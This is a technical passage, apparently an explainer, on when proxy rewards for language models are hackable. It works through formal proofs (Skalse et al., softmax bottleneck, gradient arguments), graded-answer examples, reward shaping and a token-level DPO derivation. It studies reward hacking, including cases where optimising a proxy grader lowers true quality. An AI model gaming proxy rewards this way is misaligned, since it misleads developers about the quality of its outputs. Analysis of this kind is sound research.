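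2. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\bot$ otherwise, with one draw at the start of the episode. Its return under either reward is $\lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_\bot)$, which rises in a straight line from the worst value to the best.
3. For any policy $\pi$, exactly one weight $\alpha$ gives $J_1(\pi_\alpha) = J_1(\pi)$, and exactly one weight $\beta$ gives $J_2(\pi_\beta) = J_2(\pi)$.
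4. Suppose $\alpha < \beta$. The mixture with the weight halfway between them has a higher $J_1$ than $\pi$ and a lower $J_2$, so the pair is hackable. If $\alpha > \beta$, the inequalities are the other way round and the pair is hackable again. Hence $\alpha = \beta$.

Both rewards therefore place every policy at the same fraction of the distance from worst to best. A policy that gets 70% of the way up on the proxy also gets 70% of the way up on the true reward. Written as an equation, this is

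$$J_2(\pi) = c\, J_1(\pi) + k \quad \text{with } c > 0$$

where $c$ is the ratio of the two ranges of returns.

Skalse and colleagues don't use this argument for stationary policies in general MDPs, where the mixture is usually not stationary. But in a discounted MDP, the stationary policy with the same visit counts can replace the mixture in the proof, so the easy argument also applies beyond text generation.

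One more step extends the argument to smaller, open sets of policies. We pick a policy $\hat\pi$ inside the open set and replace every other policy $\pi$ with a mixture that follows $\hat\pi$ with probability $1 - \eta$ and $\pi$ with probability $\eta$. This multiplies all differences in return by $\eta$ and keeps the policies in the same order. If $\eta$ is small enough, the mixtures all lie inside the open set. A pair that is hackable over all policies is therefore hackable inside every open set, although the gaps in return may be tiny there.

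The second set in Corollary 2 does depend on the framing. Take $\delta = 0.9$. In the bandit, for every prompt, some response must have a probability of at least 0.9. In the token-level MDP, at every prefix, some token must have a probability of at least 0.9, so a response of 300 such tokens could have a probability as low as $0.9^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The theorem covers both sets because each contains an open set.

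### What equivalence means in the bandit

The equation relates the returns of whole policies. In the bandit, we can turn it into a relation between the scores of single responses. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$, and let $D(x,y) = R_2(x,y) - c\,R_1(x,y)$. Since $J_2 = cJ_1 + k$, the expected value of $D$ is $k$ under every policy. Now take two policies that differ on one prompt $x$, where one always writes $y$ and the other always writes $y'$. Their expected values of $D$ differ by

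$$\rho(x)\,[D(x,y) - D(x,y')]$$

This has to be zero. So for any prompt that can occur, $D$ is the same for all responses. If we call that value $b(x)$, we get

$$R_2(x,y) = c\,R_1(x,y) + b(x)$$

Conversely, if the rewards have this form, then $J_2(\pi) = c J_1(\pi) + \sum_x \rho(x) b(x)$, and the last term doesn't depend on the policy.

The offset $b(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt, but the positive factor $c$ must be the same for all prompts. A grader can add five points to every answer to a hard question without changing the order of any two policies, because the model doesn't choose its questions. A reward model trained on comparisons can't determine this offset, which cancels in the preference formula, but this is harmless because the offset doesn't affect how policies are ranked.

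This is a special case of a result for all finite MDPs. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards order all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplication by a positive constant, potential-based shaping, and redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps each action's expected reward the same. In a bandit where every response leads to the same end state, there is nothing to redistribute, and shaping can only add the prompt-dependent number $b(x)$. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) similarly shows that adding a term preserves the order of policies for every possible original reward exactly when all policies have the same return under the added term alone.

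### A familiar result about utility

For a single prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses and its expected return is an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness:** a person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
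- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies it by a positive constant and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

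If two rewards order all policies for one prompt identically, they are utility functions for the same preferences, so $R_2 = cR_1 + b$. We also used independence to shrink all policies into a small open set without changing their order.

The hacking theorem adds a little to this. It assumes only that the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. That assumption alone would allow one reward to tie policies that the other ranks strictly, but the theorem shows that a non-trivial pair of rewards must also agree on ties. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare all lotteries over outcomes, but with several prompts, a policy can't change how often each one appears, so each prompt can have its own offset.

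Seen this way, the theorem is not very surprising. Policies include lotteries over responses, and two rewards rank every lottery the same way only if they match on the relative sizes of the differences between responses, not just on which response is better. The practical consequence is still easy to overlook, because some of the proxies that fail look harmless.

### A pass/fail grader

Suppose a maths question has three possible responses: a wrong answer, a bare correct answer, and a correct answer with a clear explanation. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. An automatic check gives them 0, 1 and 1. It never scores a worse response above a better one, so it looks like a simplification of the true reward.

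| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| always bare | 1 | 1 |
| half wrong, half explained | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from the mixture to the bare answer doubles the proxy return and lowers the true return by a third. The affine formula leads to the same conclusion. The wrong answer requires $b = 0$ and the bare answer then requires $c = 1$, so the explained answer would need a proxy score of 3.

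Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, with a bell-shaped true reward and a step function as the proxy. An agent in the middle can either stay where it is or move, going left or right with equal probability. Moving has the higher true return and staying has the higher proxy return.

Ordinary training can also lower the true return in the pass/fail example. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the bare correct answer 75% and the explained correct answer 20%, so its true return is 1.35 and its proxy return is 0.95. Each response has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. A gradient step on the proxy raises the numbers for both correct answers, but it raises the bare answer's number more because the model writes that answer more often. After a step of size 1, the model gives the wrong answer about 4.6% of the time,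 the bare one 75.7% and the explained one 19.6%. The proxy return rises to 0.954, and the true return falls to 1.347.

But the same kind of step raises both returns if the model starts out writing wrong and explained answers equally often and never writing a bare one. The learning rule and the framing don't affect whether a pair is hackable, but they can affect whether a particular training step lowers the true return, because a gradient step depends on which numbers the learner adjusts.

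### Two prompts with different scales

In this example, the proxy can't be hacked on either prompt alone. An algebra question and a geometry question are equally likely, and a correct answer to either has a true reward of 1. The proxy gives 1 for a correct algebra answer and 10 for a correct geometry answer.

| Algebra success | Geometry success | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.95 |
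| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 3.25 |

On either question alone, the proxy and the true reward put all policies in the same order. But the factor $c$ is 1 for algebra and 10 for geometry, so the pair is hackable. A gain of 0.1 in geometry outweighs a loss of 0.4 in algebra under the proxy, but not under the true reward. A proxy that ignores one of the questions has a factor of 0 for that question, so it is hackable for the same reason.

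Learned reward models could acquire uneven scales without anyone intending it. In the preference formula used in RLHF, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 99% of people prefer the correct answer on one question, the gap is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If only 60% do on another, perhaps because the mistake is hard to spot, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. Even if a correct answer is worth the same on both questions, the proxy would weight the first question about eleven times as heavily.

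### Is the definition too strict?

In the algebra and geometry example, the two rewards have the same optimum, which is to answer both questions correctly every time. A developer who could train the model to that optimum would lose nothing by using the proxy. The definition still classes the pair as hackable, because one imperfect model can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The pass/fail proxy is worse because "always bare" is one of its optima and earns only a third of the best possible true return.

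Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". Their main concern is its symmetry, since a behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against a proxy as much as the reverse. They point out that the first kind is usually no cause for alarm, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable pair of reward functions is far from certain to lead to hacking.

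Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and instead define reward hacking through the correlation between the two rewards. They describe an unhackable proxy as equal to the true reward up to scaling. This leaves out the offsets $b(x)$, but their objection still holds because hardly any grader gets all the relative differences right.

Applying the definition to fewer policies can make it more useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to just two, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. The optimal policy can't have a lower proxy return than the reference policy, so the rewards are hackable on this pair only if fully optimising the proxy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The paper proves that this can't happen for its repaired proxy. By the same test, the algebra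 and geometry proxy is safe, because its optimum is also the true optimum. The pass/fail proxy can fail the test, for example if the reference policy is half wrong and half explained and training ends at "always bare".

Another way is to ignore small reversals, but the result depends on which reward we use to measure them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a reversal between two models of an environment only if both gaps in return exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Applied to rewards with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this rule would count the pass/fail proxy as unhackable. A change of policy that raises the proxy return by $g_2$ and lowers the true return by $g_1$ has to raise the probability of the bare answer by $1.5g_2 + 0.5g_1$. If both gaps exceeded 0.5, that probability would have to rise by more than 1, which is impossible.

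Yet a model that writes the explained answer 99% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time has a true return of 2.97 and a proxy return of 0.99. Switching to always writing the bare answer raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 1.97. Under a rule that requires both gaps to be large, this loss doesn't count. Skalse and colleagues suggest applying the tolerance to the true return alone, in which case the loss would still count.

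## Does that theorem apply to the policies a language model can express?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because it covers sets of policies that contain an open set, and the set of policies a neural network can produce doesn't contain one. Most of the conclusion still holds, since it can be shown with an argument about gradients that doesn't need an open set. Greedy decoding weakens the theorem more by leaving a model only finitely many policies, but it gives little protection against reward hacking when there are many prompts.

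### Why a network's policies contain no open set

If a policy is in an open set, so is every policy close enough to it, including those that differ only in the token probabilities at a single prefix. With $V$ tokens and responses of length $H$, policies can vary in $V^H - 1$ independent directions. In the four-response example, the policies together fill a tetrahedron, and an open set is a solid piece of it.

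A model with a single adjustable number $p$ might write a with probability $p$ at every prefix, and b otherwise. It then gives aa, ab, ba and bb the probabilities $p^2$, $p(1-p)$, $p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, these probabilities trace a curve through the tetrahedron. The curve has no volume, and ab and ba have the same probability everywhere on it.

Large models also have too few weights to cover a solid region of the space of policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the distribution over three-token responses to a single prompt can vary in $10^{15} - 1$ independent directions, while a model with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to adjust. A smooth function can't map $10^{12}$ dimensions onto a solid region of $10^{15} - 1$ dimensions, although some very jagged continuous functions do fill spaces of higher dimension. *Language Models are Injective and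 Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with common activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic in their weights. This is a strong kind of smoothness, in which a convergent power series describes the function around every point.

### The limit in the last layer

For two-token responses, there are only about $10^{10}$ directions and a trillion weights, so counting weights doesn't show whether the model can express every policy. But the network's last layer separately limits which policies it can express.

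A language model turns each prefix into a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, giving each token a score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to 1. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) puts the logits in a table with one row per prefix and one column per token. Each row of the table is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $W$, so the table has rank at most $d$. If the log-probabilities we want have a rank above $d + 1$, the model must get at least one prefix wrong, however powerful its other layers are.

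Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated $d$ for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by collecting its token probabilities for many prompts. They found that the outputs varied in about 4,096 independent directions. The vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so with fixed last-layer weights, the next-token distribution can vary in only about 4,096 of roughly 100,000 possible directions.

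Training can also change $W$, which is enough to reach any distribution with positive probabilities for a single prefix. Sharing the same $W$ across many prefixes restricts which distributions the model can express for all of them together. Two-token responses have 100,001 decision nodes. Tables of rank 4,096 for that many prefixes form a set of about 800 million dimensions, but an open set must have ten billion.

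Trained models seem to have more structure than their last layer requires. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) builds similar tables whose columns cover whole continuations as well as the next token. Low-rank tables approximated them well, which doesn't follow from the limit on next-token logits. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pretraining. But it describes the policies that models end up with, and further training might move a model away from it.

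### A proof that needs no open set

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's weights, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the true and proxy returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ at $\theta$. Suppose that neither gradient is zero and that they don't point in the same direction, so the angle $\varphi$ between them is greater than zero. Now move the weights a small distance along

$$v = \frac{g_2}{|g_2|} - \frac{g_1}{|g_1|}$$

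To first order, the rates at which the two returns change are

$$g_2 \cdot v = |g_2|\,(1 - \cos\varphi) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad g_1 \cdot v = -|g_1|\,(1 - \cos\varphi) < 0$$

A small enough step therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The model can express the policies both before and after the step, so the pair of reward functions is hackable within the model's set of policies.

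One such point is enough to prove hackability, but there are usually many more. The quantity $|g_1|^2|g_2|^2 - (g_1 \cdot g_2)^2$ is zero only if the gradients lie on one line or one of them vanishes. In an analytic network, this quantity is analytic in the weights, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the gradients lie on different lines at one setting of the weights, a harmful small step exists at almost every setting.

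Ordinary training doesn't have to take that step. It moves along $g_2$, which lowers the true return only if the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees. The angle is about 97 degrees for the model that gave the pass/fail grader 5% wrong, 75% bare and 20% explained answers, so training on the proxy made that model slightly worse.

Unhackability remains nearly as demanding as in the original theorem. Suppose the weights can take any real values, the model samples from its own probabilities, and neither reward is trivial on the policies it can express. Then an unhackable pair must still be equivalent:

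1. Suppose two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ tie on the true return, with $J_1 = c$ at both, but $J_2(\theta) < J_2(\theta')$.
2. If we move the weights continuously from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the proxy return passes through every value in between. There is therefore an open region of weight settings whose proxy return lies strictly between the two.
3. A setting in this region can't have a true return above $c$, because switching from it to $\theta'$ would raise the proxy return and lower the true one. It can't have a true return below $c$ either, because switching to it from $\theta$ would do the same.
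4. So $J_1 = c$ throughout the region. An analytic function that is constant on a region is constant everywhere, which would make the true reward trivial.

The same steps work with the rewards exchanged, so the two rewards agree on all ties and rank the model's policies identically.

Equivalence is a weaker condition here than for the full set of policies, where it forced the proxy to be a rescaled and shifted copy of the true reward. In the one-number model, let the true reward be 1 for aa and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy give 0.5 for each a. The true return is $p^2$ and the proxy return is $p$, so they always rise together. With all policies available, the pair is hackable. Switching from a mixture of 25% aa and 75% bb to always writing ab raises the proxy return from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 0.25 to 0. The small model is safe only because it can't make that switch,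 and a larger network rules out fewer such switches.

Two rewards can have different gradients in a language model's last layer even if the earlier layers receive the same signal from both, unless a developer freezes the last layer. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that across five families of models, 95–99% of the norm of the gradient with respect to the logits was lost as it passed back through the last layer during next-token prediction. Murugan (2026) points out in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that the part that doesn't get through still trains the last layer's own weights. Murugan's experiments also didn't establish that losing this part harms training.

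### Infinite sets that go either way

Other infinite sets without an open subset can behave differently. Skalse and colleagues show this with three deterministic policies, A, B and C. Suppose their true returns are 2, 1 and 0 and their proxy returns are 2, 1 and 1.

If the set contains A and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is safe. It gives all the mixtures a return of 1 and still ranks A highest, so it only turns some strict preferences into ties.

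Now suppose the set contains the mixtures of A with B and of A with C. A mixture of 10% A and 90% B has a return of 1.1 under both rewards. An even mixture of A and C has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 1.5. Switching from the first mixture to the second is reward hacking, because it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

No path within the safe set connects A to the mixtures, so the set is in two pieces. The policies of a sampling network with freely adjustable weights form one connected set, because gradual changes to the weights can take the network from any of its policies to any other. Step 2 of the proof above relies on this connectedness.

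### Greedy decoding and rounded weights

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the resulting policy is deterministic. A finite tree has only finitely many deterministic policies, and moving from one to another is a discontinuous change, so the gradient argument no longer applies.

The last layer restricts greedy policies very little. Godey and Artzi show that even with $d = 2$, some last-layer weights allow any token to come first. Other weights can prevent some tokens from ever coming first. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example with four tokens and $d = 2$. The weights of three tokens form a triangle and the fourth token's weights lie inside it, so at least one of the other three always scores higher. Grivas et al. tested 150 models and found such tokens in 13, all translation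 models. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, then every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. A strict preference between two policies must become a tie before it reverses, and the reward at the first such tie is the required proxy.

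Suppose the true rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A proxy that lowers the reward for ab to 1 ties it with ba but doesn't reverse the order of any two outputs, so it is unhackable under greedy decoding. The pass/fail grader is also unhackable for a greedy model that answers a single question, because the model can't produce the mixture of wrong and explained answers that showed the grader was hackable.

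But the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular proxy is unhackable. Its construction starts from the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. There are 75 ways to rank four responses if ties are allowed, and only 8 of them never reverse the true order of any two responses. Those 8 include the true order itself and the ranking that ties everything, which leaves six useful proxy rankings.

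Rounding makes the set of policies finite too. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings, so strictly speaking Theorem 2 applies to every model on a computer. But if a step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return before rounding, the pair of rewards stays hackable as long as rounding changes each return by less than half the amount the step changes it.

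### More policies but no more behaviours

The two framings give different numbers of deterministic policies. For one prompt, the bandit has one per response, while the token-level MDP has one for every way of assigning a token to each decision node. With two tokens, the counts are:

| Response length | Responses | Decision nodes | Token policies | Token policies per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
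| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 32,768 | 2,048 |

A deterministic token policy visits only $H$ decision nodes, and its choices at other nodes don't affect the response. Token policies that produce the same response therefore have the same return under every reward. So under greedy decoding, a pair of rewards is hackable in the token-by-token framing exactly when it is hackable in the bandit framing.

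### Three prompts

With several prompts, even a deterministic policy can give up a correct answer on one prompt for a correct answer on another. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot, whose task they describe as a one-step bandit with eight arms, one for each set of rooms it might clean. If we replace the rooms with three equally likely questions, the arms become the eight combinations of right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers to the three questions have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each.

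| Questions answered correctly | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| third only | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| first and second | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Switching from the first row to the second doubles the proxy return and lowers the true return. As with the algebra and geometry questions, the proxy ranks the answers to each question correctly but gives the questions the wrong weights, so two minor questions together outweigh one major question, which they don't under the true reward. If the third answer were worth 2 instead of 3, the first two together would be worth more than the third under both rewards, and the pair of rewards would be unhackable.

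With more questions, the values have to be closer together. Suppose there are 1,001 equally likely questions and the model could learn to answer any combination of them correctly. A proxy that counts correct answers gives a higher score for answering the 501 least valuable questions than for answering the 500 most valuable, so the true reward must not be strictly higher for the 500. The average value of the top 500 can therefore exceed that of the bottom 500 by at most 0.2% of the middle question's value. Few real training sets are likely to meet that condition. The condition is looser if the model can't learn every combination, but the developer would need to know which combinations it can't learn.

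### A set of two policies

The two-policy guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* depends on how the method repairs the proxy. Each round, the method compares episodes from the reference policy with episodes from the policy that is optimal under the current proxy, and learns a correction from the results. Once that policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

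The proof assumes noiseless judgments, a repaired reward that fits all of them, and a comparison of every possible episode of one policy with every possible episode of the other. For a language model that gives every token a positive probability, the last condition would require judging every possible response. The paper's experiments used noisy judgments in simulated control tasks such as traffic and insulin dosing. The trained policies still outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

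The guarantee covers only the two policies in the pair. In the insulin task, optimising the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made performance worse.

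## Can a reward for a whole response be split over its tokens without changing the problem?

A reward for a whole response can be split over its tokens without changing the problem, as long as the token rewards of each response add up to that response's score. Every policy then has the same expected return as before. The split can still change how fast a model learns and what it has learned by the time training stops.

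### Potential-based shaping

Rewards that arrive late are hard to learn from, so designers often add hints along the way. A robot that has to reach a door might get a point for every step towards it. But if it loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by walking to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in such hints to rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds this term to the reward for each step:

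$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot now loses on the way back the added reward it gained on the way there. With $\gamma = 1$, the potentials of intermediate states cancel, so the added terms sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If every final state has potential 0, the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't influence.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding terms of this form preserves the optimal policy, while any other added term may change it unless we assume more about the MDP. For text we can assume more, and if the added token values have the same total for every response to a prompt, they only shift that prompt's scores by a constant, so the order of policies stays the same. If only the optimum matters, more changes are allowed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all changes that preserve optimal policies,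 and in the tree these include any that keep the same highest-scoring responses for each prompt.

### Every token-level reward is a terminal reward plus shaping

Let $r(s,a)$ be any token-level reward, without discounting, and let $C(s)$ be the total reward collected from the prompt to the prefix $s$. Only one path leads to $s$, so $C(s)$ is a single number. Let $\Phi(s) = -C(s)$ for unfinished prefixes and $0$ for finished responses, and add the shaping term to $r$.

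- If the next state $s'$ is unfinished, the new reward is $r(s,a) - C(s') + C(s)$. This is 0, because $C(s') = C(s) + r(s,a)$.
- If $s'$ is a finished response, the new reward is $r(s,a) + C(s)$, the total for the whole response.

So shaping moves all the reward to the last token, and reversing the sign of the potential spreads it out again. The argument also works with a discount factor $\gamma$ if $C(s)$ is the discounted sum and we divide the potential by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of tokens written so far.

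In the four-response example, suppose the grader gives 1 for ab and 0 for everything else. A developer splits this score by giving a reward of 0.6 if the first token is a, then adding 0.4 if the second token is b or subtracting 0.6 if it isn't.

| Prefix | Next token | Token reward | Potential before | Potential after | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
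| none | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | a | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| a | b | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the original terminal reward. Four response scores and two freely chosen potentials, one for prefix a and one for prefix b, determine the six token rewards.

Some hints still change which response is best. For example, a bonus of 2 for each a raises the total for aa to 4 and the total for ab to only 3. These token rewards also equal a terminal reward plus shaping, but that terminal reward differs from the developer's original one.

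The construction fails if two paths meet. Suppose the state records only how many tokens the model has written, so the prefixes a and b become one state. With a reward of 0.6 for starting with a, the potential of the shared state would have to be −0.6 for responses that began with a and 0 for those that began with b. The reward for the second token also can't depend on the first token any more, which restricts the possible scores:

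$$R(aa) + R(bb) = R(ab) + R(ba)$$

Both sides of the equation contain the same four token rewards. The grader that gives 1 for ab and 0 otherwise violates this equation, so no token-level reward in the merged process can reproduce its scores.

### Which goals can a reward express?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey through a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that there are tasks that no such reward can convey in some environments. The counterexample for trajectories has the same structure as the merged process above. The designer wants ab and ba to rank above aa and bb, but the equation makes the returns of ab and ba add up to the same total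 as those of aa and bb.

This limit on trajectories does not apply in the tree. We can turn any consistent ranking of the complete responses to a prompt into scores and give the model each response's score at its last token.

Only some of the limits on policies disappear. No reward can distinguish two token policies that differ only at prefixes they never reach. If we ignore such differences and there is only one prompt, a reward can express any set of acceptable deterministic policies by giving each acceptable response a score of 1 and every other response 0. With two prompts, some sets again can't be expressed. Suppose a developer wants a model to use British spelling in both answers or American spelling in both, and has no preference between the two. No reward can rank both mixed pairs, with one answer in each spelling, below both consistent pairs, because the two mixed pairs together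 contain the same four answers as the two consistent pairs and so have the same total score. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. One solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any given set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it.

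Attitudes to risk also become easier to express in a tree-shaped MDP. Suppose we prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A concave function of the points, such as the square root, can represent this preference, since it gives 2.24 for the safe option and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that for discounts of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce such a transformation of the return over all conceivable sequences of states and actions. They add that any transformation is possible in a tree.

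Skalse and Abate regard this exception as less relevant because building the new reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer work as intended in a different one. That objection is weak for text, because the appending rule is known and never changes. A developer only has to take the square root of each finished response's score. This changes how imperfect policies compare but not the best policy, which is still to write the highest-scoring response every time.

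No reward can express a goal that still isn't linear in the response probabilities. If a developer wants variety, an even mixture of aa and bb should beat both "always aa" and "always bb", but its expected return is the average of theirs under every reward. Some measures of risk can't be expressed for the same reason. Suppose we rank policies by their average score minus twice the variance. A model that writes a response worth 1 a quarter of the time, and one worth 0 otherwise, gets $0.25 - 0.375 = -0.125$. Always writing the first response gets 1 and always writing the second gets 0, so the mixture ranks below both, which is impossible under any reward.

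The same limit applies to combinations of several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if it ranks policies by a weighted sum of their returns. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 and 1. A single reward can give each response the lower of its two scores, which is 0 in both cases. But it can't rank policies by the lower of their two average scores. A policy that picks each response half the time averages 0.5 on both scores, so it would have to rank above either response alone, but its expected reward is only the average of theirs.

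### Deriving DPO one token at a time

In the bandit, direct preference optimization starts from a formula that gives the best policy directly from the response scores. A single token has no such score, because its value depends on what the model writes afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the soft Bellman equation, which calculates values backwards from the finished responses. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected future reward from prefix $s$, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It is 0 for finished responses. For every other prefix,

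$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s')$$

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a smooth version of taking the maximum, which is why the equation is "soft".

As an example, let the reference policy be the model from the four-response table, let $\beta = 1$, and let ab score 1 and the other three responses 0. At the prefix a, the reference model writes b with probability 0.3, so $V^*(a) = \log(0.7 + 0.3e)$, or about 0.42. At the prefix b, the value is 0 because both possible responses score 0. At the prompt, the value is $\log(0.6e^{0.42} + 0.4)$, or about 0.27. The best policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.69 and then writes b with probability 0.54, so it produces ab with probability 0.37, the same as under the bandit formula.

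Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one-to-one in the token-level MDP. If two rewards differ, there is a prefix and next token where they differ but after which they agree. The values that follow are equal, so the two Q-functions must differ for that prefix and token. This backward argument works because text never returns to an earlier prefix. In the other direction, the first equation gives the reward from $Q^*$, so we can treat any language model's logits as the optimal Q-function of some reward.

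Combining the equations gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. When we add this up over a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, all the values cancel except the one at the prompt:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = R(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

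$V^*(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in the bandit derivation. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, so the token-level loss is the same as the original one. The token-level derivation adds an interpretation of the individual tokens.

This cancellation needs determinism. The proof of the one-to-one match also uses it, but could instead replace $V^*(s')$ with an average over possible next states. If transitions were random, the terms in the sum wouldn't fully cancel, because each step would leave a gap between the value of the state that occurred and the average. The cancellation doesn't need the states to form a tree, however. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which compares feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes, points out that methods like DPO also apply to deterministic problems in robotics.

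Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues groups rewards that differ only by shaping into classes, and shows that a log-ratio of the form $\beta \log \pi - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ can represent every class consistent with the preference formula. This is less surprising in the tree, where a class is a list of response scores, up to a constant for each prompt. With four responses, a class and a policy each have three free numbers. The theorem also requires finished responses to have value 0. Otherwise shaping could change the total score of one response relative to another, which would change the preferences.

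Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't determine how much reward each token should get, since they only give information about the total. DPO produces one particular split because its log-ratio rewards a token for improving the response's prospects.

Rafailov and colleagues offer evidence that this split is meaningful. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The changed words stood out in the token rewards of a DPO-trained model. They showed only a few such examples and described the result as qualitative.

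### Searching for the most likely response

Suppose a program searches for a good response by looking several tokens ahead and scoring each continuation by the sum of its rewards, the terms $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $V^*$ for the prefix it reaches. By the same cancellation, this score equals $\beta$ times the log-probability of those tokens under $\pi^*$, plus a constant. Searching for high reward close to the reference policy is then the same as searching for text to which the trained model assigns high probability.

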